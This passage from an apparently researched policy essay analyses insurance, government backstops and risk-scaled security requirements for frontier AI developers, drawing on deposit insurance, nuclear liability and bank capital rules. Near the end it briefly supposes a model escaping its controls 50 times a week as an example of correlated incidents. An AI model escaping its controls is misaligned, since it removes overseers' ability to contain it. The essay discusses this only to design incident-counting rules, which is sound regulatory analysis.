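| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $30 billion | $69.5 billion | 70% |
| $2 trillion | $0.5 billion | $30 billion | $1,969.5 billion | 98% |

CSIS borrows this structure from American nuclear insurance and prefers it to the terrorism program because developers would keep some of their own money at risk. CSIS would wait for better data on AI incidents before putting the guarantee into effect. It argues that if private insurance develops well, the guarantee would never pay out "and thus would cost nothing".

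That is true of the government's cash payments, but a guarantee can change behavior years before anyone claims on it. Whether it does depends on whose money it protects. Without a guarantee, the $1 billion measure that halves a 1% chance of disaster would save Anthropic $1.25 billion in expected damages. If the law capped developers' liability at the $30 billion shared fund, Anthropic's part might be $6 billion, and the measure would save it only $30 million.

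The government could avoid this by paying only after the responsible developer had used up its own money, as the rivals would in Friedman's proposal. A backstop that started covering losses at $30 billion might suit a small developer, but it would protect most of Anthropic's money.

In a separate 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed charging developers for the government's backstop. Developers would have to join the scheme and pay a fee based on the risk each created. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and use the fees to help fund safety research.

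If the government covered all losses above $30.5 billion and charged a fee equal to the expected loss it took on, a developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 trillion of harm would owe about $19.7 billion a year. Halving that risk would save it about $9.8 billion a year, so it would have reason to spend $1 billion to do so. The fee would make the developer pay for nearly all the expected harm while it was still solvent, which private insurance can't do.

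But the result depends on the estimate. If the experts put the chance at 0.1%, the fee would be just under $2 billion. Halving the estimated risk would save slightly less than $1 billion, and the developer would reject the measure. A correct fee might also be politically impossible to charge. A fee of $19.7 billion is nearly 60% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no one could prove that the company owed so much.

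Trout and colleagues also want the government to get something in return for its promise. It could require developers to improve their security and disclose more about their models. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests that no private insurer could run itself, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The law would have to define a catastrophe in advance. CSIS cites the NotPetya dispute as a warning. Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether malware counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake. Under the terrorism program, the Treasury secretary must certify an attack before the government pays, and the Treasury has never certified one, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. An AI program could face harder cases, such as an epidemic whose origin investigators never established.

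The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance. If the government ever had to pay, it could recover some of the money through a surcharge on commercial policies, which careful and careless businesses would pay alike. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

After Provisional IRA bombings in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the market for terrorism cover, British insurers set up a mutual called Pool Re. It charges them premiums and pays the government to guarantee its claims. It has paid claims for more than a dozen attacks and has never needed the government's money. This shows that a government can charge for a guarantee and still keep cover available, though the losses Pool Re has covered are tiny compared with those from an AI catastrophe.

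### What cheap guarantees did in banking

American deposit insurance has a much longer record. From 1935 until 1993, every bank paid the same rate regardless of its risk. For most of that time, the official rate was about 8.3 cents a year for every $100 of deposits, before rebates.

In the earlier example, a bank with 92 in deposits and 8 in capital could choose a gamble that cost the insurer 6 on average. At the official rate, the bank would pay a premium of less than 0.08 whether it took the gamble or held safe assets. The insurer could have charged every bank more, but this would only have made careful banks pay for reckless ones.

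Savings and loan associations, which mostly made mortgages, had their own government insurer, which also charged a flat rate. Many were insolvent in the early 1980s after interest rates rose sharply. Their owners had almost nothing left to lose, and some made large, speculative investments with insured deposits. Cleaning up the industry cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Congress ordered the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to charge riskier banks more, which it began doing in 1993. In 1996, Congress largely undid the reform by barring the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, well-run banks once its fund reached 1.25% of insured deposits. From 1996 to 2006, more than 90% of banks paid nothing. Some brokerage firms moved tens of billions of dollars of their customers' cash into insured accounts without paying for the insurance.

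The law made premiums depend on recent losses instead of future risk. The fund looked full because few banks had failed, so most banks stopped contributing while they were making the loans that later went bad. By the end of 2009 the fund had a deficit of about $21 billion, and the FDIC had to collect three years of premiums in advance from banks that were already under strain.

It is harder to show that free insurance made banks take more risk. Flat premiums caused little visible trouble for decades, which Keeley attributed to the value of bank charters. Banks also understated risk and made bad loans for reasons that had nothing to do with premiums. The best evidence comes from comparing countries. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely where there was explicit deposit insurance. The effect was stronger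 where the insurance was more generous, where the government ran it, and where legal institutions were weak.

Premiums might be an even bigger problem for AI than they were for banking. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A developer paying $19.7 billion a year would by then have contributed $197 billion to a fund that had probably never paid a claim. Its lobbyists could easily argue for a lower fee, and Congress stopped charging most banks when far smaller sums were involved.

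### Whether developers already expect a rescue

Even without a law, developers and their lenders may expect the government to help. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the government could provide a "backstop" to help finance the company's data centers. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the United States had at least five major developers, so others would replace any that failed.

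OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad business decisions. In an interview published the same week, he said he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, and he later explained that he had meant catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, not his company's debts.

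The two statements are consistent, but the difference could disappear in a crisis. A cyberattack costing trillions could bankrupt the developer whose model the attackers used. If hospitals and the military relied on that model, the government might have to support the company as well as the victims. Sacks's argument works for a developer that simply loses money, but it is weaker if a disaster drives customers and investors away from all five developers.

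Official denials are also weak evidence that the government won't bail out a company. American officials denied for years that the government guaranteed the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2008 it rescued both. Trout and colleagues, who in July 2026 included researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, write that the government can't credibly promise in advance not to bail out critical parts of the economy. (The co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.) They cite an estimate that leading AI companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since late 2022, which would make a collapse hard for any government to ignore.

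On the other hand, CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A government willing to limit a leading developer's sales might not rush to rescue its shareholders. Public anger after an AI disaster would make a rescue even harder.

The interest rates lenders charge an AI developer would be better evidence than statements of whether they expect a government rescue. Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a large bank is to repay its debts with and without government help, and the difference shows how much support they expect. The agencies could publish the same two ratings for AI developers. If lenders charged a developer much less than its own finances justified, they would probably be counting on a rescue.

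The government could also keep a failed developer's models running without saving its owners. When a bank fails, the FDIC can set up a temporary bank that keeps customers' accounts open, while the shareholders usually lose everything. A similar law for AI could transfer a developer's models and security staff to a temporary company. The owners would still risk losing their whole stake, even if everyone knew the government would never let the models go offline.

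## Tying the required security to the developer's own risk assessment

A rule that makes developers post money before an accident has to set the amount. The amount could be higher for developers whose models are more dangerous, and since developers already assess their own risk, a regulator could use their figures. Large banks' capital requirements work in much the same way, which gave banks a reason to understate their risk.

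### What a lower estimate would save

The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) favor liability partly because it "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which often know best which are worth the money. Requiring a developer to post more security as its assessed risk rises would be meant to do the same before any accident, while the developer could still pay.

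Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, and must post security equal to its assessed expected loss. If it assesses its risk honestly, it posts $20 billion. The money sits in safe assets that earn less than the company's investors expect, which costs the developer 8% a year, or $1.6 billion. A developer whose true risk was 0.25% would post $5 billion and pay $400 million a year.

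The rule could change what a poorer developer does. A startup with $50 billion to lose would normally turn down a safety measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the 1% risk, because the measure reduces its own expected loss by only $250 million. But the measure would also cut the required security by $10 billion, saving the startup $800 million a year. Together the two savings come to $1.05 billion, slightly more than the measure costs.

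However, the startup gets the $800 million for reporting a lower risk, whether or not the risk has fallen. If it skips the measure and reports 0.5% anyway, it gains $800 million a year instead of $50 million. For a true risk of 1%, the savings are:

| Annual risk the developer reports | Required security | Yearly cost of holding it | Yearly saving from understating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 billion | $1.6 billion | none |
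| 0.5% | $10 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0.25% | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 billion | $0.16 billion | $1.44 billion |

The developer could also split the understatement between the probability and the size of the harm. A 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion harm gives the same $5 billion expected loss as a 0.25% chance of a $2 trillion harm, and each number is wrong only by a factor of two.

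If the required security scaled with the developer's own risk estimate, every reduction in that estimate would save the developer money, not only one that brought it below a release threshold. Banks had the same incentive, and they reported less risk when capital was costly.

### How other rules set the amount

The most developed proposals for AI avoid using the developer's own risk estimate. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. The fee Trout proposed in 2024 for a government backstop would depend on a survey of experts, though the survey would include the developers. Reti and Weil's catastrophe bonds would use an independent safety index.

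The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, requires no security. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months. If one company built a model and another developed it further, victims could collect the full amount from either. According to the bill, such harms are too large for any victim or business user to absorb or insure against. But it doesn't require developers to show that they could pay, and a developer with $1 billion would be liable for as much as one with $250 billion.

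Regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades in the cleanup of mines, wells and nuclear plants. Under American law, a coal company must post a bond before it starts mining. The company submits an estimate, and the regulator uses it as a starting point to set the bond at what it would cost the government to restore the land. The company has a reason to submit a low figure, but the regulator can measure the site and find out what contractors charge to move earth.

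Other rules rely on the owner's estimate even less. The 2001 Texas law set the bond for oil and gas producers at $2 per foot of well depth, or let a producer with 100 or more wells cover them all for $250,000. At about $50,000 a well, plugging 100 wells would cost $5 million, so a $250,000 bond would cover about 5% of the cost. For nuclear plants, a federal formula based on the reactor's type and power sets the minimum that owners must secure for dismantling the plant. An owner can use its own estimate to set aside more than the formula requires, but not less.

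These regulators have an easier job because they estimate the cost of work that will almost certainly be needed. A regulator that knows an AI model's size and abilities still doesn't know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

Coal regulators also let some financially strong companies promise to pay for the clean-up instead of posting money. When three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. A rule that excused an AI developer from posting security because it was rich would carry a similar risk, since a catastrophe could destroy the wealth that justified the exemption.

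### Penalties for exceptions

Bank regulators tried to encourage honest risk estimates by penalizing banks whose losses exceeded their models' predictions. This works best when a bank's errors show up quickly.

Suppose a bank reports a value-at-risk limit that is a third too low. If its trading results follow a bell curve, an accurate limit lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average, and the bank's lies 1.55 below. Losses exceed the bank's limit on about 6% of days instead of 1%. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank would expect about 15 exceptions, compared with 2.5 for an accurate model. The chance that it has four or fewer, and so avoids any penalty, is less than one in a thousand.

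Even so, the penalty doesn't remove the gain from understating risk. At ten exceptions, the 1996 rules raised the multiplier from 3 to 4. A bank that reported two-thirds of its true risk would then hold 2.67 times the true risk, 11% less than the 3 times an honest bank would normally hold. The understating bank has more to fear from the investigation that follows. Under the Basel Committee's current rules, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must stop using its model to set capital and switch to the standard calculation.

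### The precommitment approach

In 1995, Federal Reserve economists Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien suggested that regulators could stop checking how banks' models work. Each bank would choose its own capital for trading risk and pay a penalty if its losses exceeded that amount. The Federal Reserve requested public comment on this "precommitment approach" in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995). *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien 1997) modeled how banks would respond if they also had fixed-price deposit insurance.

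A bank that commits more capital pays more to hold it but is less likely to face the penalty. If the penalty is a fine for each dollar of loss above the commitment, the bank should keep adding capital until the cost of one more dollar equals the fine it can expect to avoid:

cost of capital = fine per dollar × chance that losses exceed the commitment

Suppose capital costs a bank 2% a quarter and the regulator wants losses to exceed the bank's commitment in only 1% of quarters. A fine of $2 for each dollar of loss beyond the commitment would achieve this, because a 1% chance of paying $2 costs the bank two cents on average, the same as holding another dollar of capital for the quarter. The regulator doesn't need to see the bank's model or know how risky its trades are. The bank uses what it knows to choose how much to commit, and it has to consider its traders' skill and internal controls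 as well as its statistics.

But the regulator does need to know the bank's cost of capital. If another bank's capital costs 3% a quarter, the same fine would lead it to accept a 1.5% chance of exceeding its commitment. Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, made this objection in *Commentary* (Parkinson, 1998). He noted that Kupiec and O'Brien had themselves concluded that one simple penalty would not work for every bank. The right penalty depends on each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities, which regulators can't measure precisely.

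The New York Clearing House, a bankers' association, organized a trial of the approach with ten large banks from October 1996 to September 1997. At the start of each quarter, each bank told its regulator how much capital it was committing. The banks assumed that the only penalty for a breach would be having to disclose it. According to American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed*, Jill Considine, the association's president, said after the first quarter that the banks had been conservative because they didn't want their peers or regulators to learn that they had used up their capital.

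The final results look less conservative. No bank lost more than it had committed, but *Pilot Exercise* (Considine 1998) reports that the commitments were generally well below what the internal-model rules would have required. The banks concluded that those rules required too much capital and that precommitment was a viable replacement.

Parkinson pointed out that none of the banks had lost money in any quarter, so they would have passed the trial even if they had committed nothing. Their results included trading fees and dealing profits as well as gains and losses from price changes, which made a loss less likely. The trial also produced only 40 quarterly results, too few to show much about rare losses. If every bank had a 5% chance of a breach each quarter, and the results were independent, the chance of seeing no breaches would be 13%.

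The trial also couldn't show how a failing bank would behave. The Federal Reserve had warned that a bank might not care about a penalty it would face only if it became insolvent, and asked whether restricting the approach to well-capitalized banks would solve this. It also wanted to be able to suspend penalties after extreme price moves, so that fines wouldn't stop banks from trading in a crisis. A bank that expected this would have less reason to prepare for the largest losses.

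Parkinson suggested a compromise in which a bank could commit less than the usual requirement, down to some minimum. If its losses exceeded the commitment, it would have to return to the usual rules for an extended period, probably with a higher multiplier. The Basel Committee was not actively considering precommitment at the time, and its current rules still rely on counting exceptions.

### When a penalty can restore honesty

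Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, asks how a regulator could get a bank to use the risk model it believes. In his analysis, the regulator penalizes any bank whose losses were unlikely under the model the bank chose, without having to prove that the bank lied.

Suppose a safe bank has a 90% chance of low losses in a given year, and a risky bank has a 60% chance. The regulator can't tell which is which. Without using internal models, the safe bank would earn 9 and the risky one 8. The regulator lets a bank that reports low risk keep 10 if its losses turn out to be low and nothing if they are high. A bank that reports high risk keeps 8 either way:

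| Bank | Average profit if it reports low risk | Profit if it reports high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% × 10 = 9 | 8 |
| Risky | 60% × 10 = 6 | 8 |

Each bank does best by telling the truth, so the regulator gets accurate reports, and no bank earns more than it would have without a model. This works because the two reports predict very different outcomes. If the safe bank had a 90% chance of low losses and the risky bank had an 89% chance, the risky bank could pretend to be safe and average 8.9.

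Colliard then considers models that give the same estimates of ordinary losses and differ only on extreme ones. A bank that reports the most optimistic model can borrow heavily, so a loss large enough to show that the model was wrong would also bankrupt the bank, leaving it nothing to pay a penalty with.

He finds that a regulator could still get honest reports by rescuing failed banks that had reported high risk and refusing to rescue those that had reported low risk. Without rescues, the regulator could require enough capital for banks to survive losses large enough to expose a false model, or let banks that reported high risk earn extra profit. Each option has a drawback, even when applied to banks.

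### Why catastrophes defeat these penalties

In the worked example, reporting a 0.25% annual risk of catastrophe instead of 1% saves the developer $1.2 billion a year. If the only penalty comes after a catastrophe, the developer has a 1% chance of paying it in any year, so the penalty must be at least $120 billion to cancel the gain. It must also be in addition to what the developer would lose anyway. A developer that has $250 billion and owes victims $2 trillion would lose everything without the penalty, so the effective penalty is zero.

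Colliard's remedies would be extreme at this scale. After a developer caused $2 trillion of harm, a rescue would have to leave its owners at least $120 billion better off if it had honestly reported a 1% risk than if it hadn't. The public would be unlikely to accept that, and the promise of a rescue would give the owners less reason to prevent the catastrophe. To be able to punish every developer, the government would have to make each one hold more than $2.1 trillion. Paying a developer $1.2 billion a year for reporting a high risk would remove its reason to understate the risk, but also the saving that was supposed to reward safer developers.

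A regulator can't easily wait for experience to show that an estimate was false either. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a developer's annual risk is below a certain level. If the risk stays constant and no catastrophe happens, it needs this much evidence:

| Claimed limit on annual risk | Developer-years without a catastrophe | Years for five developers with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
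| 1% | about 298 | 60 |
| 0.25% | about 1,197 | 239 |
| 0.1% | about 2,994 | 599 |

The first figure comes from multiplying 0.99 by itself, once for each year, until the result falls to 5%, at about 298 years. No model will stay in use for nearly that long, and each new one could carry a different risk.

A regulator would learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe. If five developers each have an annual risk of 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in that time. If each has an annual risk of 0.25%, the chance is 88%. A regulator could easily identify a bank with a limit one-third too low within a year, but a developer that understated its risk by a factor of four could go undetected for decades.

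Even a catastrophe would not prove that the developer had understated its risk. A catastrophe is four times as likely if the true risk is 1% as it is if the true risk is 0.25%. A regulator that had thought there was an 80% chance that the report of 0.25% was honest should therefore lower that chance to 50%. Colliard's penalties don't depend on such proof, but a court would probably want it before imposing a $120 billion fine for a false report.

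### Audits and a weaker link

Colliard's published version, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), puts more weight on supervisors' audits. It recommends making capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk than they would be if supervisors knew the true risk, because this reduces the auditing supervisors have to do.

An audit can lead to a penalty while the developer is still solvent. If auditors have a 20% chance each year of proving the understatement, a $6 billion fine is enough to cancel the $1.2 billion saving, and a company with $250 billion could pay it. Auditors could prove that a developer had left out bad test runs or ignored its own staff's estimates, but it would be much harder to prove that 0.25% was too low if the developer had used weak methods that looked reasonable.

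A weaker link between the required security and the assessed risk would reduce the temptation to understate risk, but also the reward for lowering it. Suppose the required security is $10 billion plus half of the assessed expected loss. A developer that honestly reports a 1% risk still posts $20 billion. Reporting 0.25% would save it $600 million a year instead of $1.2 billion, and halving its true risk would save it $400 million instead of $800 million. The startup with $50 billion to lose would then value the $1 billion safety measure at $650 million and turn it down.

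In the 2015 draft, Colliard also warns that a minimum capital requirement for all banks can backfire. A minimum that ignores risk restricts the safest banks most, since they would otherwise need the least capital. They lend less, interest rates rise, and riskier banks gain more by understating their risk to lend more. Something similar could happen with AI if a high minimum led the safest developers to offer less, which let their rivals charge more. This seems less likely if the minimum is small compared with what developers spend on computing power.

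### Who else could estimate the risk

A regulator could stop using the developer's estimate, but every substitute leaves someone a number to influence:

| Basis for the charge | Who estimates the risk | What someone can check before a catastrophe | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat amount by capability | The regulator, when it sets the threshold | Test results, computing power and spending | Make the model look less capable, or stay just below a threshold |
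| Outside assessment | A licensed assessor | Whether other assessors reach the same result | Choose a lenient assessor or withhold information |
| Insurance or bond price | Insurers or investors | How closely they inspected the developer, and smaller claims | Find the most optimistic seller or buy little coverage |
| Charge for near misses | A court or regulator, after each incident | The incident and its cause | Avoid looking for incidents, or suppress the warnings without reducing the danger |
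| Penalty for failed predictions | The developer | Whether the predicted number of incidents was right | Hide incidents, choose easy tests or predict only what is easy to predict |

The simplest option is a flat amount. If every model above a capability threshold requires $20 billion in security, a developer gains nothing by reporting a 0.25% risk instead of 1%. But it saves $1.6 billion a year if its model scores just below the threshold, and adding a safety measure that leaves the model just as capable doesn't reduce the amount required.

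The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require licensed auditors, sorts developers by size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, a "very large" developer has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, which covers roughly five companies. These tiers determine audit and reporting duties, but a regulator could use similar ones to set the required security. Billions of dollars of revenue would be hard to hide, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are.

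An outside assessor could consider safeguards as well as size. *The FRONTIER Act*, as published by Rep. Trahan's office, would have assessors judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risks were adequate. Judging adequacy is more realistic than estimating a probability. A regulator could convert the judgment into a few grades, each requiring a different amount of security, perhaps $5 billion, $10 billion or $20 billion, but developers would then push for a better grade.

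Letting developers choose their assessor would bias the risk estimate even if every assessor were honest. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and about two-thirds of assessors come within a factor of two of it. A developer that collected five independent estimates and used the lowest would typically report about 0.45%. Its required security would be $9 billion instead of $20 billion, saving it almost $900 million a year. Assigning assessors to developers, as Anthropic has proposed, would prevent this. The regulator could also use the median of several estimates.

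Insurers and investors, unlike assessors, lose money if they underestimate the risk. Trout argues that insurance also has an advantage over newly invented schemes because the industry is mature and governments already know how to regulate it. But insurers sometimes underprice a risk to win customers.

A developer can also gain more from looking safe under a market price than under a security requirement. The 10–14% coupon in Reti and Weil's *AI Frontiers* proposal is five to seven times the 2% that investors would expect to lose each year. If a developer convinced investors that they would lose only 0.5%, the coupon would fall to 2.5–3.5% at the same multiple. On $20 billion of bonds, far more than the market could support at first, the developer would save $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

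Investors would have good reason to be skeptical, and Reti and Weil would require developers to disclose their risk measurements and submit to audits so that investors could judge for themselves. But the most optimistic investors would buy the bonds, and they could underestimate the risk of a catastrophe for many years and still receive their interest.

Charges for near misses, such as the punitive damages Weil proposes, depend on events that have already happened, so the developer can't lower them just by changing its forecast. But someone must still estimate how much worse each incident could have been.

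### Predictions that come due within months

The penalties that work for trading losses could also work for frequent AI failures. If developers had to predict how many incidents outside evaluators would count in each quarter's tests, that prediction could also determine how much security they must provide for the quarter. A developer would pay a fine if the count was far above its prediction.

Suppose the rule requires $250 million of security for each predicted incident. A developer that expects 80 incidents must post $20 billion if it reports that number. If it reports 20 instead, it posts $5 billion and saves $300 million that quarter. To allow for bad luck, the regulator fines a developer that reported 20 only if there are more than 30 incidents, and the fine is $1 billion. If the incidents are independent, a developer that really expects 20 will face this fine in about 1.3% of quarters,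 while one that expects 80 is almost certain to face it.

Smaller understatements would be unprofitable too. A developer that expected 80 incidents but predicted 70 would save $50 million. If the regulator set the limit for each prediction so that an honest developer had about a 1% chance of a fine, the understating developer's chance would be about 14%. Its expected fines would rise by about $130 million, more than the saving. Overstating the number would also cost the developer money, because it would have to post more security.

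These penalties can be small because the regulator finds out so soon, and most leading developers could afford them. But the penalty for understating catastrophic risk by a factor of four would have to be at least $120 billion.

Bank rules suggest two ways to make the count harder to manipulate. If a bank can't produce the figures for a trading day, the Basel Committee counts that day as an exception. An AI regulator could likewise count a missing or deleted test record as an incident, so a developer would gain nothing by losing or deleting records. The Committee also asked banks to explain each exception, and treated errors in a model's basic integrity more seriously than bad luck.

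Such explanations would matter for AI because incidents may not be independent. One flaw could let a model escape its controls 50 times in a week, just as one sudden change in the markets can cause several exceptions. A regulator that counted the escapes as 50 separate failures would sometimes fine an honest developer. If it counted them as one, developers would try to blame as many incidents as possible on the same cause.

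A developer could also improve its record by fixing only the failures that evaluators count. To prevent this, the evaluators would have to change some of their tests each quarter without warning, which would make the developer's predictions less accurate. The regulator would then have to tolerate larger honest mistakes, so small understatements of risk would be harder to catch.

The problem Colliard raises about extreme losses would also remain. Two developers might both correctly predict 20 escapes a quarter but disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance that their models would help someone start a pandemic.

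A regulator could therefore set most of the security by capability and let a smaller part depend on the forecasts. If $15 billion were fixed and up to $5 billion were variable, a developer could save at most $400 million a year by manipulating its forecasts. As in Parkinson's compromise, a developer that missed its forecast could lose its discount for an extended period. But the fixed part would give developers no reason to spend money on safeguards against an engineered pandemic, because those safeguards would not lower the model's measured capability or its count of everyday incidents.
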